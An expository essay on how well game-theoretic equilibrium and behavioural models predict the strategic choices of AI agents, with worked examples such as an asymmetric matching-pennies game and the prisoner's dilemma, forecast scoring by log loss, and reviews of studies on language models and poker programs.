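# How well game theory predicts the behaviour of AI agents, and what data would show it

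## What a game-theoretic prediction about an AI agent says and how it is scored

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. For example, a shop's profit depends on its rivals' prices as well as its own, and the success of a penalty kick depends on which way the goalkeeper dives. John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and John Nash gave the field its modern form in the 1940s and early 1950s. Economists and political scientists have used it since then to predict how people, firms and states behave.

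Software now makes some of these decisions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, described groups of AI agents that trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle, and they expected energy and transport networks to use such agents too. Anyone who deploys or regulates these agents would like to know beforehand how they will act when they interact. Whether game theory can help depends on what it predicts and how its predictions are scored.

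### The parts of a game

In game theory, a *game* describes who the players are, what each can choose and know, and what *payoff* each receives for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is for that player. In the small game below, Row picks Up or Down while Column, without seeing Row's pick, picks Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

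| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row wants the picks to match (Up with Left, Down with Right) and Column wants a mismatch, just as a goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the ball goes and the kicker wants the opposite. The 9 is the only unusual prize. Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, gave human subjects this game and two others that differ from it only in the size of that prize.

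A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff given what the others do. If Column is sure to play Left, Row's best response is Up. But Column's best response to Up is Right, Row's best response to Right is Down, and Column's best response to Down is Left, which restarts the cycle. So for any pair of fixed actions, one of the players would do better by switching.

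Players can solve this problem by randomising. A *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability, and a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) defines it as requiring that each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others' play, and that those beliefs are correct. The second requirement is much harder to meet, because even a player that optimises flawlessly can be wrong about its opponent.

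Let q be the probability that Column plays Left. Up earns Row 9q on average and Down earns 1 − q. If either were larger, Row would play it every time, and Column could reliably exploit that. So an equilibrium needs 9q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/10. Now let p be the probability that Row plays Up. Left earns Column 1 − p on average and Right earns p, which are equal only when p = 1/2. In equilibrium, Row therefore plays Up half the time and Column plays Left one time in ten. Row averages 0.9 per round and Column 0.5.

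The size of Row's prize does not affect Row's own predicted play. If the prize is any positive number X instead of 9, Row's probability of Up stays at 1/2, because it depends only on Column's payoffs. Column's probability of Left becomes 1/(X + 1), which is 1/2 for a prize of 1, 1/5 for a prize of 4 and 1/10 for a prize of 9. In equilibrium, Column plays Left just rarely enough to cancel the attraction of a bigger prize on Up, although most people would guess that the prize draws Row towards Up.

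This prediction is strange, which makes it useful to test, because an agent that simply pursues the larger payoff will visibly fail it. Ochs's subjects failed it by playing Up more often when the prize was larger, as Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) recounted when they reanalysed the data in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*.

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose their actions at random. Many games have several. If two drivers must each pick a side of the road, both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one will occur, so it gives several predictions for such games unless the analyst adds a rule for selecting one.

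### Repetition and the last round

The other standard game in this literature is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would get more if they both cooperated. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) used these payoffs to test seven large language models.

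Suppose the same two players meet for ten rounds and both know the number in advance. *Backward induction* solves a game from its last move to its first. In round ten there are no later rounds to affect, so both defect. Both can work this out in advance, so they know that nothing they do in round nine will change round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same argument applies to each earlier round. The prediction is therefore defection in every round and a total of 10 points each, compared with 30 each for steady cooperation.

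A *strategy* in a repeated game specifies what a player would do in every situation, including those that never arise. Even for two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, it has five parts: an opening move and a reply to each of the four possible outcomes of the first round. An experimenter who watches one match sees only one of those replies.

The known last round carries the whole argument. Suppose instead that after each round another one follows with probability d, and that both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Following this rule earns 3 per round. Breaking it earns 5 once and then 1 per round. Cooperation is an equilibrium if

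3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d),

which holds whenever d is at least 1/2. (It rests on what the players would do after a defection, so-called off-path behaviour, which nobody observes as long as both cooperate.)

The first release of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper had this problem. It compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction, although the prompts never told the models that matches lasted fifteen rounds. The corrected version drops the comparison but still reports that the models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of valid answers.

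People often don't follow backward induction, even when they know when the game will end. In the centipede game, two players take turns either passing a growing pot or ending the game by taking the larger share. Player A can take $4 at once and leave B with $1. If A passes, B can take $8 and leave A with $2, and so on for a known number of stages. Backward induction predicts that A will take the $4 immediately. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) reports that players in laboratory experiments do this less than 10 percent of the time.

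### Advice, forecast and resting point

People who state the equilibrium of a game may mean what an agent should do, what it will do, or where a group of agents will end up. These claims are often confused, but an experiment can refute one without refuting the others.

The equilibrium of the 9-to-1 game is surprisingly weak advice for Row. If Column plays Left exactly one time in ten, every mix earns Row 0.9, so the equilibrium mix of half Up and half Down is no better than any other. If Column plays Left more often than that, Row does best by always playing Up. If Row has no idea what Column will do, it might sensibly play Up only one time in ten, because that guarantees an average of 0.9 against any opponent, while the equilibrium mix guarantees only 0.5.

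As a forecast, the equilibrium is a claim that a particular agent will choose Up about half the time. Testing it means recording the agent's choices and counting how many were Up. The forecast can be correct even if choosing Up half the time is unwise.

The claim about resting points concerns agents that adjust to one another over time. Early play may be far from equilibrium, and no agent needs to reason about the game as long as actions with higher payoffs gradually replace those with lower ones. Some results of this kind use *regret*, which is how much more a player would have earned over past rounds by always playing the best single action. Fudenberg and Levine (2016) argued in *Whither Game Theory?* that models of learning are a promising way to widen the theory's predictive power, and that researchers need to better understand how fast learning happens. Speed matters in practice because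 an equilibrium is a poor guide to next week's prices if a market of algorithms needs a million rounds to reach it.

A language model that answers one question in a fresh conversation cannot learn from its opponents, so its answers are good evidence about the forecast but very little evidence about the resting point.

### Three kinds of artificial player

Much of the recent evidence comes from *language-model agents*, each made up of a large language model, its prompts, its tools and the control code that turns its text into actions. The experimenter describes a game in words and reads the agent's choice from its reply. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work, covering tests on small games in table form like the one above, on auctions, bargaining and pricing, and on deception games such as Werewolf.

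The payoffs in these tests are usually described but not paid. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models a game very similar to the 9-to-1 game, with prizes stated in dollars, but paid nothing and never told the models to maximise their earnings. A model may therefore not be pursuing the stated payoff, so a failed prediction may mean either that the agent reasoned badly about the game or that it had a different goal.

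The payoff is better grounded for agents trained by *reinforcement learning*, because the reward directly shapes their behaviour. The agent acts many times and receives a numerical reward after its actions, and a learning rule makes well-rewarded actions more frequent. Training can still stop well short of the best response. The opponent in training is often a copy of the agent (*self-play*), so the agent may have met only one style of opponent.

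Pricing and bidding algorithms set prices in online shops or bid for advertising space. Some follow rules written by a programmer, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by one percent. Others learn by trial and error, and some newer ones are language-model agents. These algorithms overlap with other kinds of AI agent, but they deserve separate treatment because many act in real markets, where the payoff is money for the owner and outsiders can often see the prices but not the code or the goal behind them.

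### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an agent in Row's seat plays Up 70 times in 100. How badly did the equilibrium forecast of 1/2 do?

Counting correct guesses is the obvious method and a bad one. A forecaster who gives Up a probability of 0.7 and another who gives it 0.99 would both guess Up every time and both be right 70 times, though 0.99 is wildly overconfident. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, rejected accuracy for this reason and scored each model by the probability it had given to what the players actually did. *Log loss* puts that idea in convenient units. Take the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to each action that occurred, average over all the choices, and flip the sign. Lower is better. For 70 Ups in 100 and a forecast f for Up, this comes to

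log loss = −(0.7 × ln f + 0.3 × ln(1 − f)).

The equilibrium forecast of 0.5 scores 0.693, as a 0.5 forecast always does on a two-way choice. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.611. This small gap is per choice, so it adds up over 100 choices, and the full record is about 3,700 times more probable under the 0.7 forecast than under the 0.5 forecast.

| Forecast for Up | Log loss at 70 Ups in 100 | Log loss at 50 Ups in 100 |
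|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.780 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 1.204 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The bottom row is a problem for equilibrium predictions. Backward induction gives cooperation a probability of zero, so a single cooperative move makes the log loss infinite. Wright and Leyton-Brown collected human play in 142 games, and in 82 percent of them every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to something that at least one person did. They fixed this by assuming that players choose at random some fraction of the time, and estimating that fraction from data. This is sensible, but it tests equilibrium plus a fitted error rate, which allows more behaviour than equilibrium alone.

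The comparison above also slightly favours the 0.7 forecast, because whoever wrote it down had already seen the 100 choices. A fair test needs *held-out data*, which are decisions that the analyst sets aside while fitting a model and uses only to test it. The 0.7 forecast will still score better if the agent keeps playing Up 70 percent of the time, but the equilibrium forecast will score better if the agent drifts to 50 percent, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The two forecasts score equally at about 60 percent.

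The choice of held-out data affects what a test measures. Wright and Leyton-Brown held out whole games, so each model had to predict play under payoffs that were not used to fit it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted their models on 70 percent of the matches of a single bluffing game and tested them on the other 30 percent. Testing on new matches of the same game mostly checks whether the agent behaves consistently. Predicting play in a new game is much harder, and it is closer to what people want from a theory.

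A forecast that uses only how often this agent chose each action before is a *propensity baseline*. The 0.7 forecast is one if it is estimated from earlier choices and tested on later ones. Any strategic theory should predict better than this baseline; otherwise it adds nothing to the forecast for that game. The same test applies to the fitted alternatives to Nash: quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always, and level-k models, in which players reason a fixed number of steps about the others.

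The equilibrium forecast can beat the propensity baseline when the game changes. If Row's prize falls from 9 to 4, equilibrium predicts that Column will play Left 1/5 of the time instead of 1/10, while Row's frequencies stay the same. The propensity baseline can only repeat the old frequencies.

Averages can also make the equilibrium forecast look more accurate than it is. In one version of Foster's game, both players choose each action half the time in equilibrium, and the prompts listed each action first equally often. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Google's Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as Row. The pooled replies therefore split evenly between the two actions, as in equilibrium, though none of them was random. The equilibrium forecast scores 0.693 on these data, while a forecast that Gemma always picks the first-listed action would score close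 to zero.

### Cheap mistakes and bad forecasts

Another measure is payoff loss, which is how much less an agent earned than a best response would have earned. Payoff loss is different from forecast error, so a small loss does not show that equilibrium predicts well. In the 9-to-1 game, either can be small while the other is large.

If Column plays Left 10 percent of the time, both of Row's actions earn 0.9 per round. Row therefore loses nothing by playing Up 70 percent of the time, or even every time, although the equilibrium forecast that it plays Up half the time is wrong. If Column instead plays Left 20 percent of the time and Row plays Up exactly half the time, the forecast for Row is perfect. The forecast for Column adds only 0.044 in log loss, about half of what the equilibrium forecast added when Row played Up 70 percent of the time. Yet Row earns 1.3 per round when it could have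 earned 1.8 by always playing Up.

Experiments with people also show that small losses from imperfect play don't always make the outcome predictable. *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1997) bounded how much subjects lost by not playing better, given what they could have learned about their opponents. Average losses were between $0.03 and $0.64 per player, with stakes of $2 to $30. Losses that small limited the outcome to a narrow range in only one of the three experiments.

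How much a player loses by favouring one action depends on its opponent. At the largest prize that Foster tried, all six models, with reasoning on and no randomising tool, chose the big-prize action as Row in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies, while the equilibrium rate is one half. Row loses nothing by this habit if the opponent plays its own equilibrium mix, but loses nearly everything if the opponent exploits it. In the 9-to-1 game, for example, a Row that always plays Up earns zero against a Column that always plays Right.

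Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by exploiting such patterns. The estimate used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to compute the opponent's earnings. Even after the models got access to a random-number tool, the opponent could earn about 4 to 14 percent more than its equilibrium payoff against four of the six models.

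## The view that capable agents will play equilibria

People playing games misjudge probabilities, get tired, care about fairness and stop reasoning after a step or two. Those who hold this view blame these failings for much of the gap between equilibrium predictions and people's behaviour in the laboratory, and they see no reason why software should share them. An artificial agent has an objective that its developer chose, computes quickly and can practise for millions of rounds. They therefore expect equilibrium to predict its behaviour better than it predicts ours.

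Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of neoclassical economics. They called this synthetic agent *machina economicus* and reviewed progress towards it. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes said that AI and economics share a language of utility, probability and reasoning about others. The interviewer said that well-conceived algorithms make rational decisions, though humans may not always do so.

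If capable agents play equilibria, they may still do badly. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagined two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for whichever agent picked the lower number (2 each if they tie). If both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, and undercutting by one raises an agent's payoff in the same way at every shared level above zero, so the only equilibrium has both agents at zero with a payoff of 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect typical learning algorithms to end up there if each considers only its own payoff.

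Computing power helps an agent find a best response, but equilibrium also requires correct beliefs about what the other agents will do, and it's less obvious how it would get those. An agent doesn't need them in two-player zero-sum games, and it may be able to learn them if it interacts with the same agents for a long time.

### Zero-sum games and poker

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Take a penalty kick with these chances of a goal, where left and right are as the kicker sees them:

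| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | 30% | 90% |
| Kicker shoots right | 90% | 60% |

If the kicker shoots left with probability p, the chance of a goal is 0.9 − 0.6p when the keeper dives left and 0.6 + 0.3p when the keeper dives right. These are equal at p = 1/3, where the kicker scores 70 percent of the time whatever the keeper does. The same calculation for the keeper shows that diving left one time in three holds the kicker to 70 percent, wherever the kicker shoots.

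The *minimax theorem*, which von Neumann proved in 1928, says that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a number. If u(x, y) is Row's expected payoff when Row uses mix x and Column uses mix y, then

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

The left side is the most that Row can guarantee, and the right side is the least that Column can hold Row to. Because these are equal, all equilibria of the game give the same payoffs, so it doesn't matter which one a player prepares for. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent, so the player needs no beliefs about the opponent. Neither result holds in general for games that aren't zero-sum. In the 9-to-1 game above, for example, Row's equilibrium mix guaranteed Row less than another mix did.

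Agents can also reach these strategies without anyone solving the game. Suppose two learning algorithms play each other many times, and each ends with an average regret of at most ε per round. Let u be Row's average payoff, so Column's is −u.

1. Row's regret is small, so no fixed action would have earned Row more than u + ε against the mix of actions that Column played over the whole run.
2. Column's regret is small, so no fixed action of Column's would have held Row below u − ε against Row's own average mix.
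3. Row's average mix therefore guarantees Row at least u − ε, while Column's average mix never concedes more than u + ε. If both players used their average mixes, neither could gain more than 2ε by switching.

As ε shrinks, the two averages approach an equilibrium. Standard algorithms shrink ε roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The result covers only the averages. The algorithms' current strategies may cycle forever, so a developer who deploys the latest version of an agent instead of the average may deploy one that a good opponent can exploit.

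Poker programs apply this argument. In 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, which divides an agent's total regret among its decision points and reduces each part separately. This made self-play practical in games with enormous numbers of situations. In 2015 the Alberta program Cepheus came so close to equilibrium in two-player limit Texas hold'em that even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of the no-limit version.

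These programs are the view's clearest successes, but their developers were aiming for equilibrium. The programs show that engineers can produce equilibrium play in this kind of game, not that capable agents will reach it without being designed to. A language model that reads the rules of a game in its prompt hasn't run any such procedure on that game, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will play an equilibrium.

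### Learning to predict an opponent

Most commercial and political relationships are not zero-sum, but many involve repeated interaction. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players in an infinitely repeated game who know their own payoffs and start with beliefs about one another's strategies. Each player best responds to its beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, their forecasts eventually become accurate, and play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

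Compatibility here means, roughly, that a player gives some positive probability to what actually happens. Economists call this a *grain of truth*, and the probability can be tiny. Suppose an agent's opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until someone defects. The agent thinks this strategy is only 1 percent likely and gives the other 99 percent to an opponent that tosses a coin each round. Every round of cooperation doubles the odds in favour of the true strategy, so its probability reaches 91 percent after ten rounds and passes 99 percent after fourteen. If the agent had given the true strategy zero probability at the start, it would have stayed at zero after any number of rounds.

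Once an agent can accurately forecast its opponent's play, a best response to the forecast is nearly a best response to what the opponent actually does. When every agent forecasts accurately and best responds, play is close to equilibrium. The agents may still be wrong about situations that never arise, such as how a rival would react to a price cut that nobody makes.

This condition is hard to guarantee. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) found a conflict between predicting well and optimising. Suppose two agents, Row and Column, play matching pennies forever. Row wins a penny if the coins match and loses one if they don't. Each agent wants to be able to predict any opponent that a reasonably short computer program could describe. If Row follows a deterministic program, a few more lines of code turn it into a program for Column that works out Row's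 next choice and picks the opposite. Row loses every round against that program, although it could break even on average by tossing a coin.

If Row can learn to predict this opponent, it will eventually want to do something else, so its original program was not a best response to its beliefs. If Row can't learn to predict it, then Row has in effect ruled out a simple opponent barely more complicated than itself. Randomising doesn't remove the conflict, because whenever a random strategy is a best response to some belief, so is every deterministic strategy it mixes. In the published version, Nachbar (1997) concluded that in many games each player will choose a strategy that its opponent "was certain would not be played".

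The result holds for any set of strategies that meets certain conditions for treating players and actions even-handedly. If the players are impatient enough, it covers games in which neither has a weakly dominant strategy. It covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors at any level of patience. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) extended the result. As Nachbar pointed out, learning may still succeed, and the theorem shows only that caution and optimisation aren't enough to ensure it.

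Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that Nachbar's requirement was too strong, because players only need to predict the play of optimising opponents, not every possible opponent. The opponent that causes the trouble is an "evil twin" that plays to spoil Row's results. In matching pennies the twin profits from this, but in a coordination game it also hurts itself, so an optimising opponent would never do it. Under the weaker requirement, learning and optimising are compatible in many coordination games. They can still conflict in matching pennies, where a good opponent should spoil the other player's results.

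Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) gave a more ambitious reply in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. They constructed a set of strategies that contains every strategy a computer can carry out and the best responses to beliefs over that set. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) corrected and extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, and proved that Bayesian players with such beliefs converge to approximate equilibrium in known repeated games. Agents that don't know the game also converge if they use *Thompson sampling*, which means picking one hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable each currently seems, and acting for a while as if it were true.

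This removes the logical obstacle, but I would not call it a forecast about real agents. The construction is only *limit-computable*, meaning a program can approach the right answer, but there is no way to tell how close it is. It also relies on a reflective oracle, a device that all players know about and that consistently settles their beliefs about one another's beliefs. That looks a lot like the prior coordination Nachbar wanted to avoid assuming.

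### Reasonably reasoning agents

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply these theorems to language models. "Zero-shot" here means without extra training in strategic play. Kang concedes that language models are not exact maximisers, since they produce text partly at random and their choices don't always fit the probabilities they state. Kang therefore models their behaviour as close to Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one guess about its opponent's strategy from its current beliefs, then plays a best response to that guess.

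Acting on a single guess costs something, but Kang bounds the cost. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gives to the different opponent strategies. This is the chance that two separate draws would disagree. At 90 percent confidence in one of two strategies the bound is 0.18, and at 99 percent it's about 0.02, so the cost fades as the agent learns.

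The convergence result assumes that beliefs contain a grain of truth. For agents that sample as described, the opponent's true strategy must be on a finite menu of candidates, and play must eventually distinguish it from every candidate that would call for different behaviour. Following Norman, Kang also excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies. Under these assumptions, play will, with probability one, eventually become and remain close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens or which equilibrium it will be.

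The menu assumption is somewhat doubtful. An opponent that is also guessing and replanning isn't one of the simple strategies on the menu, although its behaviour may match one of them after it settles down. Kang verifies the condition only for small menus of deterministic strategies.

Kang then ran two fresh copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, against each other in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game called battle of the sexes, a game of price promotions, a game in which a helper may encourage a recipient to shirk, and a market where sellers may pass off low quality as high. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. Each condition had 20 matches.

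The model chose its actions in one of three ways. It answered directly, with reasoning switched off; it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded; or it picked a likely opponent strategy from a menu, and ordinary code then simulated the agent's options against that strategy and chose the best. The table gives the share of joint actions in rounds 190 to 200 that fitted an equilibrium.

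| What counted as a success | Direct answer | Predict, then respond | Guess a strategy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed equilibrium, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% in the quality market | 100% in all five | 100% in all five |
| One cooperative equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% in all five | 0% in all five | 99.5–100% |
| Any listed equilibrium, payoffs hidden | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
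| One cooperative equilibrium, payoffs hidden | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both counted as successes in the prisoner's dilemma, so two agents choosing by coin toss would have scored 50 percent. The second row is a harder test, and the gap there is very large. That gap fits Kang's theory well, because an agent that looks only one move ahead has no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

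But in the second and fourth rows, the prompt described the cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Kang describes this, I think rightly, as a test of whether agents can carry out a plan once they have favourable beliefs. It doesn't show whether they would have formed those beliefs by themselves, which is the harder part of equilibrium. The planning code also did the optimising that, on this view, a capable agent would do itself. And since both players were copies of one model, the results may not carry over to agents from different developers.

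### Too many equilibria

Even if capable agents do settle into equilibria of repeated games, that prediction may rule out very little. According to the *folk theorem*, which is really a family of theorems, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if players care enough about the future and each gets more than the others could hold it down to.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, patient players can cooperate forever and get 3 each per round, or defect forever and get 1 each. They can also alternate between rounds where both cooperate and rounds where only A defects, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. B accepts this because A would otherwise defect in every later round. Across all equilibria, A's average can be anything from 1, which a player can always secure by defecting, to about 4.3.

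In a recent experiment by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, all seven models cooperated nearly all the time when they didn't know how long a match would last. In another, by Kang, agents that knew the payoffs but had no planning code never achieved mutual cooperation in the final rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, although the prompt encouraged it. The payoffs and instructions differed, but patient players could behave either way in equilibrium, so neither result contradicts the theory.

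Game theory has no agreed rule for choosing among equilibria. Suppose two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. One well-known rule selects stag because it's better for both hunters. Another selects hare because it's safer. If the partner is equally likely to do either, hunting stag earns 2 on average and hunting hare earns 3. An agent can't work out which rule its partner follows just by being better at arithmetic.

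Defenders of the view can answer that history or a shared convention will determine which equilibrium agents play, and that the analyst can observe which one it is. The theory then predicts how agents will respond when payoffs change. I think this is a good answer, but it makes the forecast depend on data about the particular agents. The forecast can also be fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model of a social network in which news of a defection spreads and other players punish it. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation jumped from everyone to no one. Near such a threshold, a small error in measuring the payoffs would reverse the prediction.

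### Hard to compute and hard to learn

Another objection is that equilibria may be too hard to find, even for machines. In the mid-2000s Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* for games with several players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved it for two-player games. Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, but finding it can mean following a path through an astronomically large network until it ends. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would yield a fast method for every problem in the class, and computer scientists generally doubt that such a method exists. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because standard optimisation methods solve them quickly.

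Hardness results matter for prediction because agents that always learned to play an equilibrium quickly would themselves be a fast method for finding one. The usual reply is that these results concern the worst cases, and the games that businesses play may be much easier. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that equilibria are easier to compute in two-player repeated games than in one-shot games because, by the folk theorem, there are so many of them, though this is more complicated with three or more players. Hardness therefore seems to me a weaker objection than the multiplicity of equilibria for small markets, but a serious one for large systems of varied agents.

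The self-play argument also fails outside two-player zero-sum games, because its third step relied on Row's gain being Column's loss. Without that, low regret leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Suppose two drivers both keep left on odd days and both keep right on even days. Neither has any regret, since sticking to one side would have caused a crash every other day. Yet each driver's average is an even split between left and right, and two drivers who followed that average independently would crash half the time, while these two never crash.

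Equilibrium strategies also stop protecting the players who use them. In a three-player game, playing one's part of an equilibrium guarantees nothing if the other two players are following different equilibria. Defenders point out that this hasn't stopped progress in practice. In 2019 Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker using self-play, though no theorem guaranteed that it would. Its winnings show that it plays well, but an agent can play well while being far from an equilibrium.

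### What would count against the view

Cooperation between AI agents is rarely evidence against the view, because so much behaviour fits some equilibrium of a repeated game. A language model's mistake in a game that is new to it isn't evidence against the view either, because the learning version of the view predicts only eventual convergence. A fair test needs a game with a single equilibrium, an agent whose objective we know to be the stated payoff, and enough experience for the agent to learn.

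The service-quality game could test this view. If self-interested learning agents with ample practice kept choosing 7 when each could gain by choosing 6, and the designers had given them no way to punish a drop in quality, that would be evidence against the view. So would experienced players in the 9-to-1 game responding to a smaller prize by changing Row's frequencies but not Column's, because equilibrium predicts the reverse.

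The trend across agents matters even more than any single failure. If people depart from equilibrium mainly because they lack ability, the gap should shrink as agents become more capable. A study of 25 language models tests this directly. If the gap stayed the same or grew in games where the agents could gain by closing it, that would undercut the reason for expecting *machina economicus*.

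## The view that fitted models of limited reasoning predict better

People depart from equilibrium in regular ways. They are more likely to make a mistake when it would lose them little, and they often think only a step or two ahead. Behavioural game theory builds these regularities into its predictions. The analyst assumes a particular kind of imperfect play, described by a few adjustable parameters, estimates those parameters from recorded choices, and uses them to predict choices elsewhere. On this view, game theory can help predict what AI agents do even if they are not perfectly rational. If a language model errs in regular ways, a theory that includes the errors should predict better than one that assumes them away.

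A propensity baseline can already predict further play of the same game, so the fitted parameters are useful only if they still predict play when the game changes.

### Noisy best responses

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE) in 1995. Players in a QRE choose better actions more often, but not always. In the usual version, the probability of an action a is

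P(a) = exp(λ · U(a)) / (sum of exp(λ · U(b)) over all available actions b),

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how sharply choices follow payoffs. At zero, play is random, and as lambda grows, play approaches a best response. When there are two actions, the odds of choosing the better one are exp(λ × the payoff gap). With a lambda of 1, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1 and a gap of 3 gives about 20 to 1.

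Each player's expected payoffs depend on how the others really play, mistakes included. QRE thus keeps the correct beliefs of Nash equilibrium and relaxes only the best response. In the 9-to-1 game, let p again be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. Up beats Down by 10q − 1 on average, and Left beats Right by 1 − 2p, so a QRE must satisfy both

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))).

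If lambda is 1 and Column starts by tossing a coin, Up's expected payoff is 4 higher than that of Row's other move, so Row plays Up 98 percent of the time. Column then responds by playing Left only 28 percent of the time, which cuts Up's lead to about 1.8 and Row's rate of playing Up to 85 percent. Repeating these steps leads to Row playing Up about 89 percent of the time and Column playing Left about 31 percent of the time, where each rate is the right noisy response to the other.

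| Lambda | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| infinite (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.10 |

As lambda increases, the predicted probability of Up rises and then falls. When lambda is small, the big prize leads Row to play Up more often, and Column barely reacts. When lambda is large, Column avoids Left so reliably that the prize gives Row little reason to favour Up. Unlike Nash equilibrium, QRE can therefore explain why Ochs's subjects played Up more often when the prize was larger.

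The analyst fits lambda by maximum likelihood, which means picking the value with the lowest log loss on the recorded choices. Suppose the record shows only that Row played Up 70 times in 100. A lambda near 0.22 and a lambda near 5 both reproduce this, although the first describes a player who hardly responds to payoffs and the second a player quite close to equilibrium. Column's choices distinguish the two. If Column played Left 12 times in 100, the log loss on those choices would be 0.37 under the higher lambda and 0.66 under the lower one. An experimenter who tests a language model only as Row doesn't have this evidence.

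Some behaviour doesn't fit any value of lambda. In the 9-to-1 game, the equations never give Up a probability above about 0.90. In Foster's similar game with the largest prize, they limit the probability of Row's big-prize action to about 0.85, but the six language models, with reasoning on, chose it in at least 95 percent of replies. Giving Row and Column separate lambdas would remove the limit but add a parameter.

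### Counting steps of reasoning

*Level-k* models instead relax the assumption that players have correct beliefs about each other. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and is usually assumed to choose at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on.

The standard illustration is the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player picks about 22. The equilibrium is zero, which the choices approach as the level rises.

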